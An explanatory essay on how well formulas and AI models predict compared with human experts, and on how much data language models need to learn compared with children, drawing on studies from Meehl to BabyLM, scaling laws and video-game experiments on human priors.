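In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula should combine the facts about a case. An expert weighs the facts mentally in clinical prediction, while a fixed rule combines them in statistical prediction, though some of those facts may themselves be an expert's observations. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as who would break parole or succeed in training. The formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one.

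Later reviews confirmed the pattern with far more evidence. Grove and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) put the average advantage at about 13%. These differences are modest, and in many of the studies formulas and experts were about equally accurate. But a formula is much cheaper than an expert, so it is the more practical choice when the two are equally accurate. Grove and Meehl suggested in 1996 that the few studies in which clinicians did clearly better could be explained by chance and by clinicians having more information than the formula.

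In 1965, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that a simple formula could outperform clinicians at telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones. He asked 29 clinicians to classify 861 patients using their profiles from the MMPI, a long true-or-false questionnaire scored on several scales. Goldberg's formula added three of the scores, subtracted two others, and classified the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. It was right about 70% of the time. The clinicians averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

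A more recent example, with higher stakes, is judges deciding whether to release defendants on bail. Sunstein's column reports preliminary work on this by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others. A judge sees the defendant and the details of the case, while the algorithm had a large set of past cases. The researchers estimated that using the algorithm could cut crime by people on bail by 20% without releasing fewer defendants. This estimate is less direct than Goldberg's result because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers had to infer it from similar defendants whom judges released.

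### Why simple rules win

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a clinician may read a file differently late on a Friday or after a run of severe cases. As an invented example, suppose a clinician's judgements would correlate at 0.50 with the outcome if he were perfectly consistent, but his judgements of the same files in two different weeks correlate at only 0.64. If the variation is random, it multiplies his accuracy by the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. His actual correlation with the outcome is therefore 0.40, a fifth lower because of inconsistency alone.

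Goldberg found direct evidence of this in 1970. He fitted a formula to each clinician's verdicts, so that it imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. He used no data on which patients were really psychotic, yet the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights to every case.

Judges also differ from each other. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, admissions officers rated qualities shown in applicants' essays. Different officers' ratings of the same essay correlated at only 0.28, while a model trained on such ratings produced scores that correlated with the officers' ratings at 0.60. Learning from many ratings averages out much of what is peculiar to a single officer or reading. But the test measures agreement with officers, so the model would also score higher by learning any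 prejudice they share.

The exact weights often matter little, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979. Suppose two predictors on the same scale correlate with each other at 0.5, and the best formula gives one twice the weight of the other. Simply adding the two predictors gives a total that correlates with the best formula's at 4.5/√21, or about 0.98. Equal weights also need no training data, so they can beat carefully estimated weights when there are few cases. Once a rule includes the right facts and counts each in the right direction, it mainly has to be applied consistently.

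Where estimating the weights does help, a model can learn from more cases than any person sees. A therapist who takes on two new patients a week sees about 4,000 in a forty-year career, and may never find out what happened to many of them. Youyou and colleagues fitted their model using the questionnaire answers of tens of thousands of people. Kosinski, one of those colleagues, adds that people tend to give too much weight to one or two examples.

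Meehl also described when an expert should overrule the formula. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday. A colleague who knows that the man has just broken his leg is right to ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs. The editors on a day of big news were in a similar position. But experts can find an exception in nearly every case, and an expert who overrules the formula too often brings back the inconsistency it was meant to remove.

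### When the data do not contain the answer

None of these contests shows that the winner predicts well. The Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik et al., 2020) tested how well anyone could predict the course of people's lives. It used data from an American study that had followed 4,242 families from a child's birth and collected 12,942 variables about them by the time the child was nine. The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They released the outcomes for half the families as training data and kept others back for the test. They received valid predictions from 160 teams, many of which used the latest machine-learning methods.

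The organisers scored the entries by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the training average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one, measured at age nine, closely related to the outcome.

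Part of the explanation may be that the models had 12,942 variables to choose among but only about 2,100 families to learn from, so a complex model could easily fit chance patterns. Data on millions of families might allow better predictions, but some of what determines a teenager's grades happens after the age of nine or is never recorded in a questionnaire. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that the small sample and the missing information both contribute to the error. No people competed against the models in the Challenge, so it does not show whether a social worker would have done better or worse. But it does mean that a model can beat human judges and still predict the outcome poorly.

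### Language models as contestants

The models in all these contests learned one kind of prediction from a table of past cases, but language models can take part in a contest after reading the instructions. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three psychological tests to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They compared each model with 120 people per test. The 360 people were at two Chinese universities and had an average age of 19.

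The Iowa Gambling Task has four decks of cards. Two pay more up front but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties, while the other two pay less but make money overall. Players must learn this by choosing cards, over 80 rounds in this version. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and most increased their share of good choices faster.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and learn only whether each match was right. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. Over 64 rounds, four models beat the human participants and DeepSeek-R1 equalled them. Most of the winning models' mistakes came from still applying the old rule, while people more often made random errors.

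In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. They guess the colour of that box and bet between 5% and 95% of their points on the guess. The task has no hidden rule. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 outscored people, GPT-4o equalled them and Gemini scored lower. Across the three tests, the models outscored people in 12 of the 15 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in one.

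The score in the Cambridge task rewards a questionable strategy. A player maximises expected points by always betting 95% of their points on the more common colour, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close to this, staking around 90% whatever the odds. People staked about 25% when the boxes were split six to four, and more when the odds were better. If a player starts with 100 points and wins six of ten rounds at six to four, staking 95% leaves 0.03 of a point, and staking 25% leaves about 121. The large stakes have the higher average only because of rare runs of luck. They did produce the top scores in the experiment, where the odds were often much better than six to four, but the human strategy is hardly a failure of reasoning.

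The models also had a written record of their earlier choices and results in every prompt, while people saw each round's result on a separate page and had to remember the rest. Such a record helps considerably in a test of learning over 80 rounds. The people were first-year students playing for an average of 30 yuan (about four dollars), and they were not the strongest opponents the models could have faced. On the other hand, the five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them.

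AI systems face stronger human competitors in forecasting tournaments. In 2026 an AI won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus in which entrants estimate the probabilities of future events. Entrants cannot have memorised the answers, because the events have not happened yet. All of them can consult published news, though an AI can read far more of it and revise its forecasts more often. Luck affects the result of any single season, and finishing first among individual entrants does not show whether the AI was more accurate than the average of everyone's forecasts, which usually beats most individuals.

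### Superhuman but narrow

People often cite recommendation engines and big-data models as proof that a machine can exceed human ability without being generally intelligent. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. On some tasks, these systems predict more accurately than people.
2. Each system can perform only the kind of task it was built or trained for.
3. General intelligence requires doing, or being able to learn, a wide range of tasks.
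4. So these systems are superhuman in narrow respects without being generally intelligent.

The contests mostly support a weaker claim about accuracy than the word "superhuman" suggests. On the scale Morris and colleagues proposed, a superhuman system is better than everyone. The joke algorithm beat the average partner by four percentage points, the personality model beat spouses only when it had more Likes than most people have, and Goldberg's rule was three points ahead of the best clinician. "Better than most of the people tested" is a fair description of these results. The machines' throughput, however, is plainly superhuman, since no editor could choose separate front pages for millions of readers.

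The claim about accuracy also depends on what counts as the task. Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) use the term "inversion problem" for cases where the real goal requires understanding a mental state that behavioural data do not measure directly. A smart pantry, one of their examples, could predict better than any human which biscuits its owner will finish, but be worse than his sister at identifying what he would like to find on the shelf. The German algorithm got more clicks, but this does not establish whether it chose better stories for its readers.

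Nearly all the models in this comparison can do only one kind of task. Goldberg's rule doesn't apply to jokes, and the joke model cannot predict bail violations. The methods used to build them are much more general, since an analyst can fit a regression to almost any table of data. But the analyst, not the model, has to choose what to predict, collect the cases and decide what counts as an error. A system that combined a thousand such models could do a thousand tasks, but it still could not learn a new one without an analyst.

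The same claim is false of language models. The ones Li and colleagues tested did tasks involving card decks, sorting rules, and bets without being retrained. If they fall short of general intelligence, the reason must be something other than narrowness.

The requirement of breadth is partly a matter of definition, and someone who defines intelligence as success at a given task could reject it. But it captures a real difference between the people and the algorithm. The partners in the joke experiment were museum visitors who had never practised predicting joke ratings. They understood the task from a short explanation and came within four points of an algorithm built for it.

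## How much data people and language models need

The museum visitors could follow an explanation because they already knew a language, which they had learned by listening, talking and reading. Language models can follow explanations too, and they learn mostly from text. Language is convenient for comparing sample efficiency because researchers can count the words that people and models learn from.

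### Counting the words

*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child has encountered between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, estimates that people encounter about 200 million words by adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 an hour. At that rate, fifteen waking hours a day for 18 years, or roughly 100,000 hours, gives the same total.

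Patel estimates that the most capable language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He has to estimate because developers seldom publish the number. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many as 200 million words, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as many. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which would require about 200 trillion tokens. If a child hears a billion words, ten trillion tokens is only 10,000 times as many. A token is often part of a word, which narrows the gap slightly, but by much less than the uncertainty in the other numbers.

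These ratios compare how much text people and models take in, not how much they need. A model trained on 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in has also learned far more case law, organic chemistry and Finnish. Its developer kept adding text because more text kept helping. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child gets and see what it learns.

### Training on a child's share of words

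BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits how many words a language model may learn from. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Models in the Strict track may learn from at most 100 million words, and those in the Strict-Small track from at most 10 million. Entrants can choose their own text or use the organisers' collection, in which speech to children makes up a little under 30%. The rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and adult conversation.

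A model may train on the same text more than once, up to a total of a billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, which usually means ten passes. The organisers introduced this limit after the 2024 contest, where entries that used more computing power tended to score higher. They also consider it implausible that a child hears every sentence hundreds of times.

The small models do best at grammar. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The best entries in the 2023 contest came close to human scores on BLiMP, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). In 2025, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which had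 learned from trillions of tokens (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). By May 2026, the best English score in the new contest was 80.75%, compared with 50% for guessing, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

So a language model does not need trillions of tokens to learn most of English grammar. Wilcox (2025) draws the same conclusion from the first contest, but adds that the models do not learn in a way that is plausible for a child. With far more data, models can also do better than people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment on sentences in which other nouns separate a verb from its subject, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." After seeing two examples, Chinchilla, a large model, chose the right verb form more often than people did on almost every type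 of sentence tested.

Grammar is only part of knowing a language, and the small models do much worse on the rest:

- **Reading comprehension.** Charpentier and colleagues found that the 2025 entries scored below people on tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, even after extra training on each task.
- **Keeping track of things.** One test describes objects moving in and out of boxes and asks what a box now contains. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list ten of the leading Strict-Small entries from September 2026, which scored between 17% and 29%. The 2025 version of the test had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%.
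- **Physical common sense.** The same ten entries scored between 36 and 41 on questions about everyday actions and objects, where guessing would score 37.5.
- **Conversation.** Charpentier and colleagues gave an award to a study of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

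The small models also fail at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the input. The organisers hoped to replace some of the extra training with written prompts, but found that models trained on so little text could not use them reliably. They cite earlier research on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction heads form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than a BabyLM model sees in ten passes through its training text. A twelve-year-old has encountered far fewer words but can follow the instructions for a new card game.

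Progress has been slow. No entry in the 2025 Strict track beat the organisers' own models, which used the design that had won the year before. The winning entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the organisers' best model averaged 63.0. The Strict-Small winner beat the organisers' best model by only one point, 58.3 to 57.3. Larger gains are still possible in newer parts of the contest. *Qwenfant* (2026), an entry in the new track for English, Dutch and Chinese, averaged 50.2, compared with 38.9 for the official model. About nine points of that gain came from preparing the text better, and less than one from using a larger model.

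It is unclear how closely BabyLM matches the way children learn language. Researchers have not agreed on what a realistic corpus for a child would contain, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), and they still dispute how well the tests measure real knowledge of grammar. The training text includes film subtitles, which young children rarely learn to talk from, and the models get none of the gestures, objects and replies that come with speech. The results are therefore good evidence about what a present-day network can learn from 100 million words of text, but weaker evidence about why children do better.

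### Would a bigger model need less data?

BabyLM entries are tiny by current standards, often with around 100 million parameters, and larger models learn more from the same text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted how often each of thousands of facts appeared there. They tested which facts the models could pick out from a list of options. For facts that appeared fewer than about a thousand times, a Llama-type model with 208 million parameters was right 29.1% of the time, and one with 360 million parameters was right 32.7% of the time. The larger model had no advantage on more common facts.

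Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve relating each model's accuracy to the number of times a fact appeared. On these curves, a fact has to appear about 240 times for the smaller Llama-type model to have an even chance of getting it right, and about 110 times for the larger one. The counts are rough, because the researchers included any sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, even if it didn't state the fact.

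If a bigger model needs less data, perhaps a big enough one would need as little as a person does. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel estimates that the largest models have around 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, those models would need to be 20 times as large to match the brain's size.

A scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data grow, makes it possible to estimate what the extra size would buy. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to more than 400 language models in 2022 and used their results to design Chinchilla:

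L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to limited data. These two terms are much like the approximation and estimation errors of a spam filter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

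The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same computing. Increasing N by 1% lowers the size term by about a per cent of its value, and cutting D by 1% to pay for this raises the data term by about b per cent of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

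The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the model become infinitely large while the total loss stays the same. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to take up the whole amount, which means the model needs only a smaller number of tokens, D′:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the 2022 constants, this is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten. Most of the saving comes early, as the middle column shows:

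| Size of model | Saving in data, 2022 constants | Saving in data, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 times larger | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times larger | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Infinitely large | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

The 2024 constants come from *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the 2022 estimates and found that those estimates fitted the data poorly. Using 240 of the original data points, they estimated *a* to be about 0.35, close to the original figure, and *b* to be about 0.37, significantly higher than the original. The correction makes the possible saving slightly smaller.

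An infinitely large model could thus match one trained on 10 trillion tokens after training on about 1.2 trillion, which is still nearly 6,000 times what a person takes in. Increasing model size alone could reduce the data needed by a factor of 50,000 only if both exponents were about 0.06, far from either estimate. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

That conclusion is sound for models trained in the usual way, but its derivation assumes that the model starts out compute-optimal and that equal loss means equal ability. A model with half the optimal number of parameters for its data would benefit more from adding parameters, which could reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 13. Two models with the same average loss may also be good at different things.

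The 2022 formula has separate terms for size and data that are added together, so extra parameters help just as much with little data as with a lot. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact. On one collection of training runs, its errors in predicting the loss of larger models were about a third as large as the 2022 formula's. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the 2022 advice on how to balance size and data holds up well, but that advice is for models people train, and nobody can check a formula's predictions at infinite size.

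Finally, the formula describes a single model trained on fresh text with the methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. A different method could have different constants or follow a different formula, so the limit of 8.5 applies only to gains from size alone.

### Learning more from the same text

Developers are running short of new text while computing power continues to grow, so researchers have started to study how well a model can do with a fixed amount of text and as much computing power as it can use. Training a very large model on the same text many times leads to overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a way to avoid this with 200 million tokens of text, about as many words as Patel's adult has encountered.

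The researchers strengthened the regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values like the one in the film recommender. With the right penalty, the loss kept falling as the model grew. They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. This helps for the same reason that averaging the judgments of several admissions officers does. They extrapolated the results to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, and estimated that their standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do equally well. They also trained a single model to imitate an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling.

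Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain. Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens, together matched the performance of a standard model trained on a billion tokens. The ten models have about 180 parameters per token in total, whereas the usual rule of thumb from the 2022 work is one parameter for every 20 tokens. Q Labs measured the tenfold saving against its own standard model, so it may not be comparable with the 8.5 above. But the scaling law does not cover repeated passes or ensembles, so there is no reason its limit should apply to them.

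These experiments cast some doubt on Patel's view that sample efficiency may not have improved much in recent years. At the scale of a child's experience, it has improved by a factor of five to ten within about a year, though with much more computing. No one knows whether the improvement would be as large for a model trained on trillions of tokens, although *Pre-training under infinite compute* predicts that it would persist with more data. Even a tenfold improvement would leave at least a 5,000-fold gap between people and models, by Patel's figures.

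Another approach is to use computation to generate new text from existing text. Yang and colleagues gave their BabyLM model shortened restatements of its training passages, which left room in the word limit for more material. They found that restating a passage and repeating it exactly teach a model to use context in different ways, and that which is better depends on what the model has to learn. A model can often predict the next word from the words just before it, without learning to keep track of earlier information, such as where a key is after someone moves it from a drawer to a box. Yang and colleagues therefore hid more of the nearby clues later in training, but this raised their overall score only from 42.02 to 42.25.

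Mayer Martins and colleagues replaced some of a small language model's training text with practice at writing stories. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave each story up to three points for readability, coherence and creativity, and training then adjusted the small model's parameters to raise its scores. A model trained on 90 million words of text, followed by practice with a million words of input, wrote better stories than one trained on 500 million words of text.

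This saving is impressive, but it doesn't count everything the model learned from. The small model practised by writing 331,200 stories of up to 100 tokens each, and the judge that scored them had learned from far more text than any child hears. The same judge also scored the final stories, so the model was tested by the judge it had practised on. Practice was almost useless for a model that had read only 20 million words, and its stories scored close to zero throughout. On the standard BabyLM tests, the model that had read the most improved at keeping track of objects, from 30.3% to 33.1%, but its other results changed little.

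Developers of large models use a similar method on a much larger scale. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data. The model attempts a problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do the same textbook problem once or twice. A checker picks out the successful attempts, and the model learns to produce more like them.

### When inefficient training pays

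A firm that sells a language model may not care how many examples the model needs. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would retire or die long before finishing and, even if trained, could work on only one project at a time. A model can finish the reading because it can process so much text so quickly, and once it has learned a skill, every copy has it.

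Sample efficiency matters less the more often a task comes up, because the cost of training is spread over more uses. Suppose a firm spends $500 million on teaching a model bookkeeping, and five million businesses then use it. The training costs $100 per business, less than a one-day course for one employee. If only 500 businesses needed the skill, it would cost each of them $1 million, and hiring a person would be cheaper.

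Patel bases his claim that training is this inefficient partly on job advertisements. Companies that supply training data recruit specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of these experts, and the industry earns billions of dollars a year. He also argues that data must be the main source of progress, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and a rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface but cannot see its training methods. The short gap is suggestive but not conclusive evidence, because methods also spread when researchers publish them, change employers or rediscover each other's tricks.

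The economic argument works for tasks that a firm can anticipate. Patel thinks sample efficiency still matters for work that often involves unfamiliar problems, for which nobody could have prepared examples. An accountant may spend most of the week on routine entries and then have to make sense of a client's unusual arrangement with a cousin's company. Patel thinks software engineering involves a lot of such work, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

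Lappin's review of recent experiments offers some support. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, language models do well on examples similar to their training data, but their scores drop quickly on examples from other sources. He concludes that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. It is harder to say how much this limits a model at work. A firm can keep adding unfamiliar cases to the training data as they turn up, and a case that is new to one accountant may be routine across five million businesses, so Patel's argument is strongest for problems that are new to everyone.

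Research is full of such problems. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how to make learning more efficient. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do this. In one small attempt, Yang and colleagues say, an AI system called Qiushi Engine carried out their BabyLM research autonomously, from reading the literature to running the experiments. Its model had the highest overall score on the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September 2026, 0.45 points ahead of the best entry from anyone else.

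## Whether evolution and childhood count as training

A teenager who has never driven can learn in about 20 hours, while engineers train self-driving cars for years. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this comparison in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). He said the best driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples, plus millions of simulated practice runs.

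Critics of the comparison object that the teenager does not start from nothing. She has spent 16 years seeing, moving and riding in cars, with a brain that evolution had shaped before she was born. On this view, the driving lessons only adapt an already trained mind, much as a developer adapts a finished language model to a new job. Similarly, the 20 hours don't include the time that a newcomer to Britain who speaks no English must spend learning the language before taking the theory test.

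In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel replies that the gap survives this correction. He estimates that even with all 16 years included, the teenager has had at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. Public mileage figures allow a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its self-driving software under their supervision. At 30 miles an hour, and with 15 waking hours a day for the teenager, the ratios are:

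| | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 76 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,800 times |

Tesla's mileage supports Patel's estimate. Waymo's falls short of it, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. The companies may not train on every mile their cars drive. The teenager's training data is more uncertain, because most of her 88,000 waking hours had nothing to do with roads. Counting all those hours gives the lowest estimate of how efficiently she learned, while leaving them all out greatly overstates it.

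### Removing the clues from a video game

Researchers can test how much people rely on earlier learning by making that learning useless. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this with a game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to collect a key and take it to a door. Touching a pink monster, landing on spikes or falling off the lowest platform sends the player back to the start. The researchers changed how the game looked or responded, but kept its structure and the shortest route to the door the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

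| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need alternating left and right key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers look like treats, and the key and door look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
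| Plain blocks stand among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 or slightly more | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes. So did reversing the arrow keys.

Players of the original game could see from the picture what to do, and nearly all reached the key before the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. With all the visual cues masked, people moved almost at random and visited nine times as many positions as in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the average leaves out players who never finished, it understates how hard this version was.

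The masked versions might have been harder for people only because they were harder to look at. To check, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning agent, which started with no knowledge of keys or monsters. Removing the clues about what things were, where the objects were and what could be climbed did not significantly affect its performance. When things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many steps. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears on the screen and so has a built-in prior that similar-looking things are similar.

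Earlier learning accounts for some of the human advantage, but the experiment leaves much of it unexplained. In a pilot study, 40 people finished a small game in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million. Masking the visual cues in the full game made people take 11 times as long, about 20 minutes. At the pilot's pace, that is about 65,000 key presses, or a sixtieth of what the agent needed for the easier pilot game.

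Even then, the players still had some of their priors. They knew that objects fall, that the left arrow usually means left and that a game has a goal. Dubey and colleagues built a harder version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent is also old, and newer agents learn from much less play.

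Dubey and colleagues compared their results with the order in which babies acquire these priors. Babies as young as two months expect an object to move as a connected whole, and by three to five months they group things by similarity. At about 18 months they learn to tell a safe step from a cliff, and at around 18 to 24 months they become quick at recognising individual objects. Removing the priors that appear earliest slowed players most. This fits the idea that childhood is a form of training, but a skill that appears at two months may come more from evolution than from experience.

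Priors can also make people perform worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. Reaching her ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What a genome can hold

If evolution trained the human brain, it had to pass on the results through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record, for a total of 750 megabytes at most. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte for each base pair. The largest language models take up terabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or about 17,000 for each bit in the genome, so the genome could not list their strengths even if it specified nothing else about the body.

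This rules out storing a network anywhere near the brain's size, but a genome could still hold valuable priors. A short description can specify a large structure if the structure is regular. The convolutional prior in Dubey's agent takes only a few lines of code, yet it applies to every part of the screen. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that the loss functions were more important. In an animal, the loss functions would include drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity.

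Dubey's small game shows how much data a drive can save. A standard agent rewarded only for finishing did not come close in 10 million steps. The agent that took about 4 million steps also had a form of curiosity, an extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict. The code for such a reward is tiny compared with a trained network.

Whether to call this inheritance "training" is partly a choice about what to count. One reason to count it is that natural selection needed an enormous number of lives to produce it. But if the inheritance is a better way of learning, then people do have a better learning algorithm than current machines, as those who see a real gap argue.

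Patel also argues that evolution cannot explain why machines need so much data after their initial training. Developers collect material from hundreds of experts to teach a language model a new skill, but an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. This is a good point about skills that training must add to a model's parameters, but it applies less to in-context learning, because a large model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once.

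### Sights, sounds and people born without them

Children may take in more data than a count of words suggests. LeCun estimates that all public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much information as a child receives through vision in the first four years of life, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Measurements of the eye give a similar figure. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from guinea-pig cells, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A small child is awake for about 16,000 hours in four years, so each eye would send about 7 × 10^13 bytes in that time, though the two eyes see much the same scene.

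Patel's estimate is much lower. He puts everything a person senses by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, this is about 280 tokens per waking second, whereas LeCun's estimate implies 1.7 million bytes per second. The two figures are compatible if most of the bytes are repetitive. For example, a kitchen wall sends nearly the same signal to the eye from one second to the next. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens through all five senses, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of text has taken in 100 times as much.

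His main reply is that people born blind or deaf reach normal general intelligence, which is true however bytes are converted to tokens. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the same argument and adds that it holds for people who are both deaf and blind. By his rough estimate, vision supplies more than 99% of the data that the senses send to the brain. If the volume of data made people intelligent, people born blind should be at a severe disadvantage in every kind of thinking, but they are not.

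Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than the 200 million words he estimates for a hearing person. This point is less convincing because signs are words too, and a child of signing parents may see as much language as other children hear.

A blind child still hears, touches and moves about, and chooses what to pick up next. A modest amount of well-chosen experience may teach more than a huge number of images. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how babies of about eight months throw toys off their highchairs and watch them fall, in effect testing whether gravity applies to everything. A helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall. A language model in its initial training can't choose what to learn from, and learns from whatever text its developers supply.

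The argument from blindness is also about general intelligence, whereas driving is a narrower skill. Judging the speed of an oncoming van is largely visual, and the teenager has practised judging distance and movement by eye since infancy. That experience may explain much of why she can learn to drive in 20 hours, even if it explains little about why she can reason.

### The size of the brain

Even if the brain is bigger than any artificial network, its size would not come close to explaining why people need so much less data than language models. Under the published scaling laws, making a compute-optimal model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by less than a factor of ten.

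That limit does not apply to self-driving cars, whose networks have to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Making a network bigger saves much more data when the network is too small for the data it learns from. If limited size contributes ten times as much to the loss as limited data does, then with the constants fitted to language models, a network of unlimited size could match the small one with roughly 700 to 5,000 times less data.

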